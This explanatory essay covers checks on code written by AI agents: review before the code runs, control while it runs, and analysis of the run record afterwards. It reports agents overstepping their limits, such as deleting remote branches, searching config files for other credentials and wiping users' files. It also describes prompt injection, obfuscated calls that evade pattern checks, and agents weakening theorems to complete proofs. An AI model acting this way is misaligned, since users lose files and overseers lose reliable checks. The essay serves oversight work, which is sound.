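# Checking Code Written by AI: Review Before It Runs, Control While It Runs, Analysis of the Record Afterwards

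## What are the three points at which a person can step in?

An AI coding agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that carries out what the model writes. A user describes a task in ordinary words. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hours. The best-known products are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such products have reached millions of users. Many of these agents work on the user's computer with the user's privileges, so they can delete any file the user can.

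A person overseeing an AI that writes code can read the code before it runs, stop the code while it runs, or study the record of the run afterwards. What each option involves depends on how the model's text becomes actions on a computer.

### From text to action

A language model produces only text. The harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, opens and deletes files.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a message to the user, the turn is over. If it replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to run "ls", the command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the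 whole prompt back. The model can then use the list of files to propose another step. This cycle of proposal, execution and observation repeats until the model replies with a message.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the task "fix the failing tests": run the tests (small programs that check whether the main program works), read the errors, find the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Claude proposes each step based on the result of the previous one, and one session can go through hundreds of rounds. A person can't check most of the code before the task begins because it doesn't exist yet.

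The harness implements some tools itself, such as reading a file or replacing a line, and it can compare every request for these with a rule. The agent can also use the shell, which accepts any command a person could type, including one that runs a program the agent has just written. The harness then has only the command to check. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the script.

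Every request passes through the harness, so it is a natural place for a check. The harness can pause the agent and show the user a permission prompt before carrying out an action, or block certain commands entirely. It can also keep a record. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine.

Telling the agent what it must not do is a much weaker safeguard than any of these. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may omit instructions. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. They found 28 in which instructions had been lost this way and 38 in which the model did not follow an instruction it still had.

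### Before, during and after

The division into three comes from *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024), an essay that sets out their company Conjecture's plans for building AI that people can understand. They complain that AI developers can add capabilities to a system simply by training it on more data, without understanding it any better, whereas in most engineering understanding has to come first. They propose treating AI as software, made of parts that people can read, test and repair.

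One phase of the plan covers "horizontal scaling", which means adding more and more parts, none much harder than the others, until the system can handle a wide range of tasks. The whole system is not simple even if each part is, so the plan addresses how a developer can keep "oversight of the whole system and its capabilities, and confidence in its safety". Its answer starts with a human in the loop, who can step in at three points. Static analysis means reviewing the code before it runs. Runtime analysis means monitoring the code as it runs and pausing it when needed. Trace analysis means using the execution record afterwards to work out what happened.

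Programmers have long thought about faults in this way. Earlier in the same essay, Leahy and Alfour write that a bug can be caught while a program runs, after it has run or, best of all, before. They praise type systems, which are rules that let a computer reject certain faulty programs without running them. Agents change who writes the code and how soon it runs. An agent may put its program to serious use a second after writing it, whereas a person's program may wait days.

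Static review is any examination of code before it runs, whether by a person, a program or another model. Runtime control covers every means of watching, pausing, blocking or confining code as it runs. "Control" is a better word here than "analysis" because watching a deletion is of little use without the ability to stop it. The trace is the stored record of a run, with its instructions, code, actions, results and times.

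The permission prompt is a form of runtime control, although it resembles static review in that the user reads a command before the harness executes it. The prompt appears in the middle of a run, concerns one action on one particular machine, and keeps the agent waiting. Reading the trace also counts as runtime control, rather than later analysis, if a monitor does it while the agent is still working and can halt the agent. Leahy and Alfour wanted a programming language with this built in, which would check the recent trace and, if something seemed wrong, stop until a person had looked.

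People don't always step in where they can. Leahy and Alfour expected AI to take over parts of all three checks once experts had worked out how to do them well, and it has already taken over much of runtime control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would start with a permission classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. One reason was that users approved 97% of the permission prompts anyway. Users who are watching can still stop the agent at any moment by pressing a key.

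### Voyager

The example Leahy and Alfour had in mind was a program that plays Minecraft, a computer game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools from them and has no set goal. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which was built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The program is old by the standards of the field, but it is a simple example of a system that builds on its own code.

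GPT-4 first proposes a task based on the game character's possessions and surroundings and on which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. It then writes a short program to carry out the task in JavaScript, a common programming language. The surrounding software runs the program in the game and returns game messages and error reports to GPT-4. For example, GPT-4 may learn from a game message that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots, or from an error report that the acacia axe it tried to craft does not exist in Minecraft. GPT-4 revises the program and the software runs it again.

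A second instance of GPT-4 acts as critic. It receives the task and the character's current state, judges whether the task has succeeded, and if not, suggests what to do. If the critic judges the task successful, the system stores the program in a library as a "skill", filed under a description of what it does. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, the system moves on to another task. For each new task, the software adds the five stored skills whose descriptions fit best to the prompt, so that later programs can call earlier ones. The prompt also includes an instruction to write functions generic enough for reuse.

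Wang and colleagues put the character into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and in eleven without it. On average, it needed about 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. The library mostly improved speed, which is a good reason to want a system that keeps the code it writes.

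No human approves anything in this loop. Voyager learns, in the paper's words, "without human intervention". The only check is the critic, which uses the state of the game after the program has run. This tests whether the program worked, but it is a poor test of what else the program did. A skill that fetched the iron but destroyed a village on the way would presumably pass.

Voyager's design is of little concern in Minecraft, but Leahy and Alfour call it "quite unsafe" by default if the same design controlled the keyboard and mouse of a real computer, because nothing limits what such a system might learn or do. They still like the design because Voyager stores what it learns as short programs in a language people can read, rather than as numbers in a neural network. A person could read each skill before it ran, pause it or trace it. It is unclear whether people could keep this up as the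 library of skills grew, and Leahy and Alfour already found that some of Voyager's skills were badly put together.

### Why an agent's action does harm

A check works better if you know what it is meant to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the company's permission classifier, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

One problem is overeagerness, where the agent works towards what the user asked for but goes further than the user would have allowed. In a case adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, an agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials. Such behaviour isn't hostile, and it is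 hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving.

Anthropic's second category is the honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 made this kind of mistake when it unexpectedly deleted some users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced in July, that the model had most often tried to change the setting for the home folder's location to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home folder itself. This happened mainly when users had given the agent full access and switched the protections off.

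An attacker can also plant instructions for the agent, which engineers call prompt injection. This is possible because, in the agent loop, the harness adds whatever the agent reads to the prompt. A sentence hidden in a web page therefore ends up in the same text as the user's request, and the model may act on it. Finally, a model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

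It is hard to establish how often each cause occurs. In 130 of the 290 reports of Zhong and colleagues, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent, and in 21 it followed planted instructions. But these are only the cases that somebody noticed and wrote up, and a stolen password is easier to overlook than an empty folder. A complaint about lost files is also unlikely to show whether the model had a goal of its own. The reports do show that the model is seldom the only cause. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of them, and the user's approval, or habit of approving everything, contributed to 105. The counts overlap, so harm often required both a bad proposal and something that let it through.

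Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right for runtime control. The cause matters more to someone reading the code, because an attacker, or a model with its own goal, has a motive to make harmful code look innocent, while a model that is merely overeager or mistaken does not.

### A function that deletes old files

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on a computer. The agent writes a short function that goes through a folder and deletes every file more than a year old. The folder contains a link to a drive that the whole office shares. A link looks like a folder but only points to one somewhere else. If the function follows links, it will start deleting everybody's old files on the shared drive.

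A reviewer who read the function before it ran would see that it deletes files without checking for links, but would not see the link itself, because that is in the folder, not the code. Runtime control applies to the deletions as they are attempted, so a harness that looked up each file's actual location could block the first deletion on the shared drive. Someone who read the trace afterwards would find the function, the command that started it, the time and, if the function had printed one, a list of the lost files.

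If the harness shows the user only the command that starts the function, the user learns nothing about the shared drive. The user may also have little time to react. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a real case from September 2026 in which an agent followed links of this kind and emptied the folders behind them in under two minutes. The user cannot count on undoing the damage, either. Claude Code can restore earlier versions of files, but Anthropic warns that a restore skips linked files and cannot undo actions on remote systems. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the harmful cases they analysed reached outside the project the agent was working on, and that 40% of those with a known outcome were beyond full recovery.

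The story describes an honest mistake, but the same function could also come from an agent that was asked only to list the old files and went on to delete them, an agent following a note that an attacker had left in the folder, or a model whose goal was to delete the shared files. The loss would be the same in each case.

| Check | What it has in front of it | When it acts | Prevent, limit or explain? |
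|---|---|---|---|
| Static review | The text of the code, usually without the files it will meet | Before the code runs | Can prevent harm |
| Runtime control | Commands and, with the right tools, their effects on real files | While the code runs | Can prevent an action if it blocks it in time; otherwise limits the harm |
| Trace analysis | The record of instructions, code, actions, results and times | After the run | Explains harm and can help to limit what follows; cannot prevent what has happened |

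## What can be established about code before it runs?

Suppose the agent's function for deleting old files looks like this in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def delete_old_files(folder, cutoff):
    for item in folder.iterdir():
        if item.is_dir():
            delete_old_files(item, cutoff)
        elif item.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
            item.unlink()
```

The function goes through a folder, calls itself on each subfolder, and deletes each file last changed before the cutoff date (`unlink` means delete). A reader who knows Python well will see that the third line is dangerous, because `is_dir()` is also true for a link to a folder, so the function will follow links wherever they lead.

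Someone who reads code before it runs can already know something about every future run. Leahy and Alfour argue that readable code also helps assign blame. If an engineer at Facebook had added a line to its recommendation code that made users from an ethnic minority 10% less popular, a court could find the line and then the person who wrote it. If a neural network had learned to do the same thing, no line of code would specify it.

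Six lines of code are easy to read, but agents write thousands, so people use programs to check them. There is a mathematical limit to how well this can work.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. For example, a text search can find whether a program contains the word "unlink", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever deletes a file.

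The theorem follows from Alan Turing's older result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text. The new program would loop forever if the algorithm's answer is "finishes" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm cannot be correct for every program.

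Now suppose a company sells a perfect deletion checker. Take any program P and wrap it like this:

```python
def wrapped():
    simulate(P)            # P cannot touch real files in here
    delete("old.txt")
```

The wrapped program runs P and then deletes a file, so it deletes the file only if P finishes. A perfect deletion checker could therefore determine whether P finishes, for every P, and Turing showed that no program can do this. The same argument works if the second line sends a password to a stranger or divides by zero.

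The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to analyse. We can see, for example, that the six lines above can delete files. Because a real computer has finite memory, an analyser could in principle follow a program until a memory state repeated. But one gigabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, which makes this method impractical. An analyser meant to handle any program must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer.

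An analyser is sound for a certain fault if every program it passes is free of that fault, so its miss rate is zero. It is complete if it passes every program that is free of the fault, so its false-alarm rate is zero. (Some builders of bug-finding tools swap the two terms.) Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that rejects every program is sound and one that passes every program is complete. Rice's theorem shows that no analyser can be both and always give an answer.

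A tool that checks code before it runs can sensibly decline to analyse some of it. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a tool that parses shell commands so that an AI assistant called Netclaw can run familiar ones without asking the user. When a command depends on variables set elsewhere, as `rm -r "$TARGET"` does, the tool reports that it can't analyse it. Stannard also deliberately designed the tool to make no guarantees about whether a command is safe or what is in the environment around it. A tool this limited is useful as long as something else, such as a permission prompt, handles the commands it declines.

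### How static analysers work

A type checker assigns each value in a program a type, such as whole number, text or file path, and checks that every use of the value fits that type.

```python
def cutoff_date(days: int) -> float:
    return time.time() - days * 86400

cutoff_date("365")
```

The function expects a whole number of days and the last line gives it text, so the checker reports an error. Without the checker, Python would write "365" out 86,400 times in a row and then fail when subtracting the result from a number. In languages built around strict types the check is sound, so a program that passes never confuses text with numbers. It also raises some false alarms, because the checker will usually reject a bad call even in a part of the program that never runs.

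The guarantee is narrow, since everything in the deletion function has the right type whether or not a path contains links. Programmers can make types guarantee more by defining a special type for "path inside this project". Only one function would be able to create such paths, after checking where each one really leads, and the deletion code would accept nothing else. The type checker still can't determine where a link leads, but it can guarantee that every path passed to the deletion code has been checked.

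Pattern rules are cruder and very common. A rule might flag every call to `shutil.rmtree`, the Python function that deletes a folder and everything in it. The analyser turns the program into a tree of its grammatical parts, so that spacing and comments make no difference, and searches the tree for matches to the rule's pattern.

```python
shutil.rmtree(folder)                     # the rule matches
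getattr(shutil, "rm" + "tree")(folder)    # same effect, no match
```

The first line triggers the warning even if the folder holds only temporary files. The second doesn't, because the program assembles the command's name only when it runs. An attacker might write it that way on purpose. Another rule against `getattr` would catch the second line, but it would also flag many harmless programs.

Some faults lie in the route data takes through a program, even though no single line looks wrong. Taint tracking follows untrusted data from where it enters the program to where it could do damage.

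```python
name = request.args["folder"]          # text from a stranger
command = "rm -r " + name
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)    # the shell runs it
```

If the stranger sends `old; rm -r /home`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command and then deletes everybody's home folder. To catch this, the analyser needs lists of untrusted data sources, dangerous calls, and functions that make data safe. It marks `name` as tainted, then marks anything computed from it, including `command`, and raises an alarm when a marked value reaches the dangerous call. It often fails to track tainted data that goes into a database and comes out again. A cautious analyser can treat everything from the database as tainted, but this causes many false alarms.

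Coding agents make this worse. If an agent reads a web page that contains planted instructions, an analyser that reads program text cannot determine whether those instructions led the model to propose a command. It would have to treat every command proposed after the agent read the page as tainted.

Symbolic execution takes the most work. Suppose a user can choose to keep files for between 1 and 12 months, and a function turns the choice into days:

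```python
def days_to_keep(months):
    days = months * 30
    if days > 300:
        days = days - 360
    return days
```

The program then deletes everything older than that number of days, so a result of zero or less would empty the folder. The analyser runs the function with a symbol, m, in place of a number of months. After the first line, the value of `days` is 30m. At the "if", the analyser follows both branches. Where 30m is at most 300, the result is 30m, which is never less than 30. Where 30m is more than 300, the result is 30m − 360, and the analyser uses a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying given conditions, to check whether this can be zero or less. The solver finds that 11 months gives −30 and 12 months gives 0. Tests with 1, 3 and 6 months would not have revealed the error.

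A program can have too many paths for a tool to explore them all. Each additional "if" can double the number, so forty can produce about a trillion paths, and each extra pass through a loop adds another. Practical tools stop at some limit and leave the rest unexplored.

All these methods require someone to define what counts as a fault. That is easy for crashes, which are almost always unwanted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the harder case of logic bugs, where software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, Python can delete every file on a shared drive without reporting an error. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. However, a model's opinion of code can be wrong, and guaranteeing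 that the code follows the rules requires someone to write them down.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement, called the specification. A person or a model writes the code and then a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, that the code meets the specification. A checker, itself a fairly small program, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

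An example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, and which *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines. One of its main theorems amounts to this:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
for all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes
```

A proof can cover every file of up to a gigabyte, too many files for anyone to test, because it reasons about data in general. It often uses induction, showing that a claim holds for an empty file and that, if it holds for a file of some length, it also holds for a file one byte longer.

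This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program. A proof covers one program, and the search for one may fail, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. The checker also rejects an invalid proof from a hostile author, since it checks only the steps.

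Formal verification used to take a great deal of labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, among the method's first big successes in software. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions. The usual example of the labor involved is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

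Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs share. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can only show that the inputs it tried were harmless. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about all inputs, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs.

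EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory the program should not access). The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

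A few weeks is far less than 20 person-years, but the two efforts proved different theorems. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker, because an image library could meet that standard and still turn every picture upside down.

The proofs also describe a simplified computer. Each program has all the library code it needs built in and runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. RISC-V processors are simpler in design than the x86 chips in most PCs. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and load some of the supporting code from the machine when the program starts.

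*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a more ordinary machine, covering complete runs of a program on an x86 processor under Linux. The work is harder on x86, where one routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions, against 14 on RISC-V. The theorem assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It does not rule out a crash while the program is starting up.

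### What a proof leaves open

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed every sign that lean-zip's code had a proof, then set a Claude agent to attack it. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. When a program requested the largest possible block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own use. The total exceeded the largest number the runtime could store and wrapped around,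 so the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes.

A specification can also fail to match what people wanted. The theorem about lean-zip, taken alone, would be true of a program that didn't compress anything. If both functions returned the data unchanged, decompressing would still give back the original.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded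 for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

The version of a program used in a proof can also differ from the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Translating code by fixed rules, or proving things about the compiled program directly as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids much of this mismatch.

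Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved. This seems right, particularly for code written by agents. Nobody needs to read 600,000 lines of proof, but if the same model wrote the specification, the code and the proof, a person still has to read the specification and the list of assumptions.

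Consider what this would mean for the deletion function. A first specification might be that every old file the function can reach is gone afterwards and every newer file remains. With a little tidying, the function would meet it, and would empty the shared drive in doing so. A better specification adds that nothing outside the chosen folder may change. The attempt to prove this would fail at the third line, which is useful, and the agent might respond by adding a line that skips links:

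```python
        if item.is_symlink():
            continue
```

The proof now succeeds if symbolic links are the only links in the model of the file system. Windows also has junctions, for which `is_symlink()` returns false. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 was following junctions. A valid proof can therefore cover a function that is still dangerous on the user's machine.

### What the text does not contain

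The function gets its folder and cutoff date from whatever calls it, so neither value appears in the six lines. A mistake in either can make it delete the wrong files. The cutoff may depend on the computer's clock, and the folder may come from a settings file that another program recently changed. The function also has the permissions of the account that runs it, so the same code would delete files on the shared drive under an administrator's account but fail to do so under a restricted one.

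Some of the code may not exist yet when the reviewer reads the program:

```python
exec(urlopen(settings["update_address"]).read())
```

This line downloads text from an address in a settings file and runs it as Python. A reviewer could visit the address, but the server may send something else tomorrow. Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem because they rely on packages that other people write and update. A team can record a fingerprint of each version it has reviewed and block all others. This protects against later changes, but not against anything the team missed in its review.

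Even a complete review of a program's source code may miss harmful behaviour, because the compiler that translates the code can add it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, is the classic account of this problem. Thompson described altering a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a secret password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change, so he described a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again. Thompson could then remove both from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, and could not discover the alterations by reading the source.

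Proofs about compiled programs partly address the risk that a program differs from its reviewed source, since they examine the instructions that run. Leip gives independence from compiler bugs as one reason for working at that level. But a proof only rules out the faults its theorem covers. A login program that accepts a secret password could still be proved never to crash. Agents make the old problem of programs differing from their source more of a practical concern, because an agent that can install packages or change build settings can alter the program built from the reviewed code.

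Suppose the function skips links and junctions, the compiler translates it faithfully, the cutoff is exactly a year ago, and the folder is the one the user named. If the folder contains the only copy of the user's tax records from three years ago, the function will still delete them, as its specification requires. To foresee that, a reviewer would need a list of the files and some idea of what they meant to the user, and the list would be reliable only until somebody saved another file.

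## How many faults do human and AI reviewers find by reading?

Few teams prove anything about their code, and instead have somebody read it. On most projects, a programmer or agent that wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that must be reviewed before it is merged. A good reader can use knowledge that isn't in any specification, and might ask whether the old files in a folder include anyone's tax records. But reading is slow, and readers miss things.

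### Reading speed

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines, not counting comments. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

For a reading rate we can use Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which analysed about 600 programs whose authors had reviewed their own code. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer worked well, in that it caught more than half of the faults. At that rate, reading Bun once would take:

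```
535,496 lines / 200 lines per hour = about 2,677 hours
```

That is 67 working weeks for one person. Finishing within the 11 days would take about 30 people, each reading for eight hours a day. These figures are based on the length of the old program. The pull request with the translation added more than a million lines, which would take 5,000 hours to read. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to take a reviewer six and a half hours to read. Someone who knew the Zig version well could go faster, but even at five times the speed the new code would take 1,000 hours.

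Sumner relied instead on tests and AI review. Bun's existing test suite, which has a million individual checks, also worked for the new version. Two further instances of Claude reviewed every change. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner spent much of the 11 days reading the output of this process, and when something went wrong, he changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand.

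The reviewers caught real bugs. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then released the memory that held it. The library closes connections a moment after the request, so it would have used the released memory and then released it again. Rust's compiler normally rejects such errors, but it had accepted this one. Such catches are good evidence that the reviewers were worth having, but calculating a miss rate also requires a count of the faults they missed.

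### Reviewing twice as many changes

Bun is an extreme case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a more ordinary one, a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a gain of about 50% to developers' own adoption and use of AI, but they can't tell how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

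The number of pull requests tripled, because the company also had more people writing code. The number of people reviewing grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Given the tripled total, this implies that the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

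The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, according to He and colleagues. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Some of these silent reviewers may have read every line, but it seems unlikely that most did, given how much more they had to read.

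The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly, even though you might expect all this to let more faults through. It is unclear how reassuring that decline is.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a month, of which 50 are faulty, and notices and reverts 10 of the faulty ones. A year later, the team merges 2,000 changes in a month, of which 200 are faulty, but it reads less carefully and notices and reverts only 20. The revert rate is 1% in both months, although the share of faulty changes has doubled and the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 40 to 180.

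A fault may also take time to show. The function that deletes old files would count as a success until somebody put a link to the shared drive in the folder. And a programmer who does find the fault may well fix it with a new change, leaving the old one in place. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. They acknowledge that this test is coarse, because they could not see which files a fix had changed. They also had no data on outages or other incidents.

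They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. I think a flat revert rate supports that much, because people would have reverted more of the new code if a large share of it had been plainly broken. But the rate would also stay flat if faults that nobody noticed were slowly building up.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, provides much larger samples. In *What to Cut?* (2026), Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues examined 1,664 merged pull requests in which agents had written Python code for 197 projects. The projects merged 75.6% of them without any revision after the agent opened them.

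Watanabe and colleagues wanted to predict which functions people would delete during review. They did not count the faults present or the faults reviewers found, so their data can't give a detection rate (faults found divided by faults present) or show that reviewers find something wrong in only a quarter of agents' work. A pull request that nobody revised may have been flawless, or nobody may have looked closely. A revision may fix a fault or reflect a change of plan. The sample also excludes every pull request that reviewers rejected, and some of their best catches would be among those.

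Often no person leaves a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample had a recorded review. Of those, agents alone had reviewed 58%, people alone 8%, and both 34%. So people left reviews on about 30% of the agent-written pull requests in the sample, and about a quarter of what they wrote in those reviews was commands to an agent. People can also read a change without leaving a record on the website.

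Results differ a good deal between projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source code from AI developers and from larger organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

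Some studies look for faults in code that has already passed review. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) applied Pylint, a program that checks Python code against pattern rules, to 239 merged pull requests in which agents had reorganised existing code. The agent had introduced at least one new warning in 54% of them. Most of the warnings concerned style, documentation or the way a file imports other code, so a busy reviewer might reasonably have ignored them. More than half of these pull requests also removed old warnings.

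A reviewer can't tell from a change alone whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the project. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 617 pull requests to one project and compared each new function with the project's existing functions. On its measure of similarity, agents' pull requests scored 1.87 times as high as people's. Duplication matters because a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may leave it in the other. Across a larger set of projects, reviewers expressed less anger and disgust at agents' pull requests than at people's, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that plausible code makes reviewers less careful. Reviewers may also see little point in being angry with a program.

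The most widely quoted comparison comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. It compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports 10.83 findings per pull request for AI and 6.45 for people. Automated tools produced these findings, which may or may not be actual faults. They also counted an average of 2.4 "critical" issues per pull request written by a person, which seems implausibly high for working open-source software if "critical" has its usual meaning. The ratio between the two groups may still be informative, though it could partly reflect longer pull requests or a difference in the kinds of task people give to AI.

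### Automation bias

Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers used to have to understand an unfamiliar program before they could change it, since otherwise the change wouldn't work. An agent can now give a reviewer a finished change that passes its tests, so even a competent programmer might approve a faulty change while wrongly believing that he or she understands it.

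People are poor at noticing gaps in their own understanding. Spinellis cites psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines much better than they did. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work less. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated function, and to overlook omissions, such as a missing test. Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-written code can be harder to spot because the model produces what is likely to come next, so even its wrong code looks right.

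Reviewers of agents' code also have less information to work from. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that reviewers traditionally checked an author's reasoning, which the author could explain. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code is finished. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A fairly simple partial remedy is to have the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out, and to attach this record to the pull request.

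Spinellis argues from psychology and presents no new measurements of code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI-written review. They found more minor problems than without it but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it commented on. So it is risky to assume that a person plus an AI reviewer will find everything that either would find alone.

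### OpenAI's code reviewer

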